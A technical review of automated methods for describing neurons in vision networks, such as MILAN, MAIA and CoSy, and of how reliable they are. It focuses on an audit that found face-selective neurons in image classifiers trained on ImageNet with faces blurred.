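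Researchers disagree about what monkeys know about faces from birth. The review *Face processing in animal models* (2024) argues that they have a coarse, inborn representation of faces. Part of its evidence is an experiment by Sugita, in which Japanese macaques raised for months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. Arcaro and colleagues had already questioned this reading of the experiment because the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant.

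Arcaro and Livingstone's account resembles the general-features explanation. They suggest that neurons in these regions first respond to round shapes, which faces share with objects such as clocks, and that experience then makes the neurons more selective for faces. Face-selective neurons in adult monkeys still respond to round objects.

### What happens when blurred models learn a face task

Yang and colleagues tested how well networks trained on blurred images could learn to recognise attributes of faces. They took networks trained on each version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a task that used 5,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of headshots with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The scores below are mean average precision, which measures, out of 100, how well a network ranks photographs that have an attribute above those that don't. The bottom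 row is the average for all eight network designs they tested.

| Network | No earlier training | Ordinary ImageNet | Blurred faces | Grey patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.8 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| ResNet18 | 45.1 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| ResNet50 | 48.7 | 42.8 | 50.9 | 50.4 |
| Average of eight designs | 45.2 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.8 |

AlexNet did clearly worse after training on blurred images, but ResNet18 did equally well after either kind of training, and the averages are almost the same. ResNet50 scored unusually low after ordinary training, but even without that score, the three averages for pretrained networks are within a point of one another.

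Yang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training teaches the networks only low-level features unrelated to faces, and that the networks learn about faces during fine-tuning. The audit casts doubt on this because it found neurons that respond to faces in models trained on blurred images, before any fine-tuning. Their suggestion could still be partly right, because a neuron can respond to faces even if the network developed it for something else, and fine-tuning could then adapt it. Deleting the face neurons before fine-tuning would show whether they help with CelebA.

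Grey patches hide everything inside the face box, but blurring leaves some traces. If those traces taught networks much about faces, networks trained on blurred images should do better on CelebA than networks trained on images with grey patches. On average they don't, though fine-tuning on 5,000 faces might hide a small difference.

### Which explanations survive?

General features are the best-supported explanation. They account for the weakly selective channels in networks trained without human faces and for those channels' insensitivity to face inversion. They also fit the CelebA results. Selectivity before training has the least support as a complete explanation, although the random starting weights might put some neurons closer to face selectivity when training begins.

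It is less clear whether general features can explain all 142 neurons. The audit could not distinguish weak selectivity from strong, so some of them may be no more selective than the deprived AlexNet's channels. Researchers could check by measuring the 142 neurons with Xu and colleagues' method. If the neurons typically respond about 1.3 times as strongly to faces as to the next-highest category, general features would probably be enough. If the ratio is closer to the ordinary AlexNet's 3.6, the networks must have learned something more specific about faces from the blurred photographs.

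Missed faces, blurred heads and animal faces could all contribute to the response, and none of the experiments rules any of them out. Showing the neurons blurred human faces and clear animal faces would help to separate these sources. So would counting face neurons in the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on images with grey patches. Those images have the same missed faces and animals as the blurred ones, so a much lower count than in the blurred models would make the traces left by blurring a likely cause.

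Another option is PASS, a dataset of images without people that Asano and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a replacement for ImageNet. Networks trained on PASS would not learn from blurred heads, and their training images would include human faces only if some had been missed when the dataset was filtered. PASS has no labels, so a fair comparison would also need networks trained without labels on face-blurred ImageNet.

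## How reliable are MILAN's descriptions, and has later work borne out the audit?

In later comparisons, MILAN's descriptions mostly predicted neurons' behaviour less well than newer methods' descriptions did, and in one test they were close to random. The audit does not depend on the descriptions alone, because Hernandez and colleagues also inspected each face neuron by hand. But they looked at exemplar sets, as MILAN does, so their check has the same main weakness.

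### What an exemplar set leaves out

MILAN describes a neuron from only 15 images, so it may label a neuron "faces" even if clocks and dinner plates activate it almost as strongly. A person inspecting the same images would agree with the label.

The top images also depend on the collection they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), which Hernandez and colleagues cite, showed the same effect in a language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron could suggest one concept in one body of text and a different concept in another. Similarly, the top images for a unit labelled "faces" might be monkeys and owls in a collection of wildlife photographs. In a collection of portraits, even a neuron with a mild preference for round shapes could have faces as its top images.

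A mask shows where a neuron fired, but not what made it fire. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes an experiment in which adding a bow tie to an image of a human face increased a neuron's response. Similar edits, such as changing only the hair length, could test the audit's neurons that seemed to respond more strongly to women's or Asian faces.

Hernandez and colleagues call MILAN's descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy" in the impact statement of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They say that MILAN complements careful expert review but does not replace it.

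### Do people agree with the descriptions?

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced Describe-and-Dissect, which uses existing models, whereas MILAN trains its own. One model captions each of the images that most activate a neuron, and a language model condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate. The method chooses a candidate partly by how strongly its pictures activate the neuron, so unlike MILAN, it tests its descriptions on new images.

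Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN, NetDissect and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score each concept in a list against many images. It then picks the concept whose scores best match the neuron's activations.

Mechanical Turk workers looked at the top ten images for each of 800 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They rated how much they agreed that each description fitted most of the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and chose the best description.

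| Method | Average rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| NetDissect | 3.14 | 12.7% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% |

A rating of 3 meant that the worker neither agreed nor disagreed, so MILAN's average was barely better than neutral. Workers saw the images with the highest average activation across the whole picture, but MILAN describes the images with the highest peak activation. Bai and colleagues accept that peak images would probably have suited MILAN better.

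They also cast doubt on MILAN's original validation, which measured agreement with human captions. They chose 103 neurons in ResNet152 for which at least two of the three captions in MILANNOTATIONS were similar, and scored several methods' descriptions against the captions using three measures, including BERTScore. Describing every neuron as "depictions" scored better on average than any of the methods, including MILAN, on all three measures. Agreement with these captions is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate, since a word that fits any neuron can score best.

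### Do the descriptions predict activations?

A harder test is to use the description to predict which images will activate the neuron. Bai and colleagues did this with a method similar to the audit's search for the word "face". They took category names from three image collections, including CIFAR-10, and found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to each name. They then measured how well each neuron's activation separated images of its category from other images.

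The measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a random image of the category activates the neuron more than a random image of something else. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neurons found through MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.59 and 0.65, and those found through Describe-and-Dissect scored between 0.70 and 0.74. The network may have had no good neuron for some categories, which would lower both sets of scores.

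This suggests that searching MILAN's descriptions often turns up the wrong neurons. Hand inspection in the audit would have removed many of these, but it could not find face neurons that MILAN had described as something else.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested descriptions in *CoSy* by giving them to an image generator. If "striped fabric" is a good description of a neuron, generated pictures of striped fabric should activate it more than ordinary photographs do. They checked the method on output neurons, whose correct description is the name of a category. The correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random names. They then applied the method to 50 neurons near the end of each of six networks. INVERT, the third method in the comparison, chooses the dataset label whose images a neuron's activations best separate from the rest.

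| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's scores are close to those of random names. Kopf and colleagues attribute much of this to abstract descriptions, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can't easily draw. They averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image, which may also have lowered MILAN's scores.

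Neither problem necessarily affects the audit's face neurons much, since image generators can draw faces, including close-ups that fill the picture. The scores also varied widely from neuron to neuron, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, so a poor average does not mean that MILAN described the face neurons badly. Researchers could apply CoSy to the 142 neurons directly. CoSy is still a standard benchmark, and *LINE* (2026), a newer description method, generates images of concepts in a similar way.

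Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) introduced MILAN's successor, MAIA, in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Four of them had also worked on MILAN. MAIA is a vision–language model that runs experiments on a neuron before describing it. It can find the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit them and measure the response. The researchers consider earlier methods, including MILAN, useful almost only for suggesting hypotheses.

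They compared MAIA with MILAN and with human experts who had the same tools. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate it and for neutral images. For each description, a second copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that fitted best and the seven that fitted worst. An accurate description should give a large gap between the neuron's average activations on the two sets of images. The table shows the gaps for 100 neurons in ResNet152, though the experts described only a quarter of them.

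| Part of ResNet152 | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Block 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Block 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Block 3 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Block 4 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

MAIA's advantage comes almost entirely from the last block. In the first two blocks, none of the descriptions were much use, including the experts'. MILAN did reasonably well at the two ends of the network, but the choice of ResNet152 favoured it because MILANNOTATIONS includes descriptions of ResNet152 neurons.

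Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose behaviour they knew exactly, including some that responded to either of two unrelated things. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73 per cent of comparisons, and the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 per cent.

### Testing the whole range of activations

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that rating a description against a neuron's top images measures only recall, the share of images that activate the neuron which also fit the description. It doesn't measure precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. They therefore use the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across a full set of images.

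In a simplified example, a neuron is on for 1 per cent of images and off for the rest, and every image that turns it on contains a human face. The description "faces" then has perfect recall. But about 17 per cent of ImageNet's images contain faces, and most of those leave the neuron off, so precision is only 6 per cent. The correlation between the neuron being on and the image containing a face is 0.22. If a second neuron is also on for 1 per cent of images, but only half of those contain faces, the correlation drops to 0.09. Both neurons could still have exemplar sets made up entirely of faces.

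MILAN's average correlation was 0.092 for neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50 and 0.019 for neurons in a vision transformer. The best method, Linear Explanations, scored 0.241 and 0.297 respectively when limited to one concept per neuron. MILAN takes a map of activations as input, but each transformer neuron gave only a single number, so the researchers filled a map with copies of it. They say this may explain part of MILAN's low score on the transformer.

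These scores came from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, which judged whether each image contained the concept. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP, which could have helped it. In a second study, Mechanical Turk workers judged the images, with some help from SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues tested only the five best single-concept methods, which did not include MILAN. Linear Explanations again scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.195.

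CLIP-Dissect scored 0.160 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.120, although Describe-and-Dissect had ranked higher when workers rated top images. The two were roughly level on ResNet-50, but Describe-and-Dissect fell behind on the transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the highest activations. A newer method can therefore fit the exemplar set better than MILAN and still describe the neuron poorly.

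All these comparisons came from researchers who had developed a competing method. Oikarinen, for example, helped to develop CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations and Describe-and-Dissect, and three of the researchers behind CoSy had worked on INVERT. Even so, MILAN is probably a weak method by current standards, since it did badly on several quite different measures and one of the unfavourable comparisons came partly from researchers who had developed MILAN.

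### One neuron, several features

Better descriptions would not help much if single neurons were the wrong things to describe. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) summarises the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons. Each feature would then correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.

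Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared neurons with directions in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They got 256 directions by grouping images according to the pattern of activation across the layer's 256 neurons. They measured how similar the top five images were for each neuron and each direction, and found that the directions' top images were more alike.

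Klindt and colleagues added a prediction test because using only top images would have repeated MILAN's weakness. The test gave a program the top images for a neuron or direction and measured how often it could pick which of two other images produced the higher activation. The program was more accurate for directions than for neurons, even when the test images produced less extreme activations. The gain was largest when the program compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by category, so the result may not carry over to face neurons in later layers. Bau and colleagues had earlier found that AlexNet's neurons match more concepts than random mixtures of them do. The two findings are compatible because the directions Klindt and colleagues tested were not random.

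If features share neurons, the number of face neurons can't be read as a count of face features. A network could spread one face feature over several neurons that each respond more strongly to something else, and the audit would miss it. Several face neurons could also carry the same feature, and the audit would count them all. Blurring might therefore change the count by changing how a network distributes information about faces, without removing a third of that information.

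The same applies to recognising individuals. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts neurons in the human brain that fire for one person, such as Jennifer Aniston, with distributed coding, in which a population of neurons carries the information together. If a classifier used distributed coding for identity, no description of a single neuron would show that the classifier could recognise individuals.

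The most common remedy is now the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few features at a time, chosen from a large set. Researchers then describe these features instead of the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure of how specific a feature is to one concept. It compares a large set of unseen images with one another, giving more weight to those that activate the feature more, and doesn't rely on a fixed number of top images.

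### Has anyone repeated the audit?

No published study appears to have repeated the face-blur audit with newer tools, so later work has neither confirmed nor contradicted the counts of 142 and 213. A few studies have looked for other unintended features in vision models.

The closest parallel is Bai and colleagues' study of a ResNet-50 trained to classify land in satellite images. Describe-and-Dissect labelled 42 per cent of the neurons in the network's last block "fishing". Deleting all of them left accuracy unchanged at 95.3 per cent. Deleting the 30 per cent labelled "pink" or "purple" cut accuracy to 24.3 per cent, although it is hard to know how much of the drop was due to colour without also testing the deletion of the same number of random neurons.

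The images used to describe these neurons included both ordinary ImageNet photographs and satellite images. That may be why a land classifier seemed to have so many fishing neurons, though they could also be left over if the network was first trained on ordinary photographs. The audit likewise used clear faces to describe networks trained on blurred ones, so its face neurons could be as unimportant to the classifier as the fishing neurons were.

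Rott Shaham and colleagues used MAIA to look for bias in the outputs of a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. For a given category, MAIA generated images and looked for the kinds of image that the classifier recognised less readily. It found only broad weaknesses, and none for some categories, such as flagpoles.

In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background. The test pictures switched the backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons and chose 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 scored 83.7 per cent on the test pictures, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original network and 70.5 per cent for 22 random neurons. MAIA can therefore find neurons that matter to the network's decisions, but it still needs human supervision, partly because it tends to look for evidence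 for its first guess and to draw conclusions from too few images.

MAIA is expensive for large audits. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to describe 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 transformer neurons. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder but affordable once a cheaper step has narrowed them down to a handful. The face audit has already narrowed the blurred and unblurred models to 355 face neurons, and running MAIA on all of them at those prices would cost between about $230 and $410.

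Researchers still write descriptions from the examples that activate a feature most, but some now also check them on other examples. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes each feature of a vision–language model from at most five top examples. Unlike MILAN, it then tests whether the description separates other examples that activate the feature from random ones.
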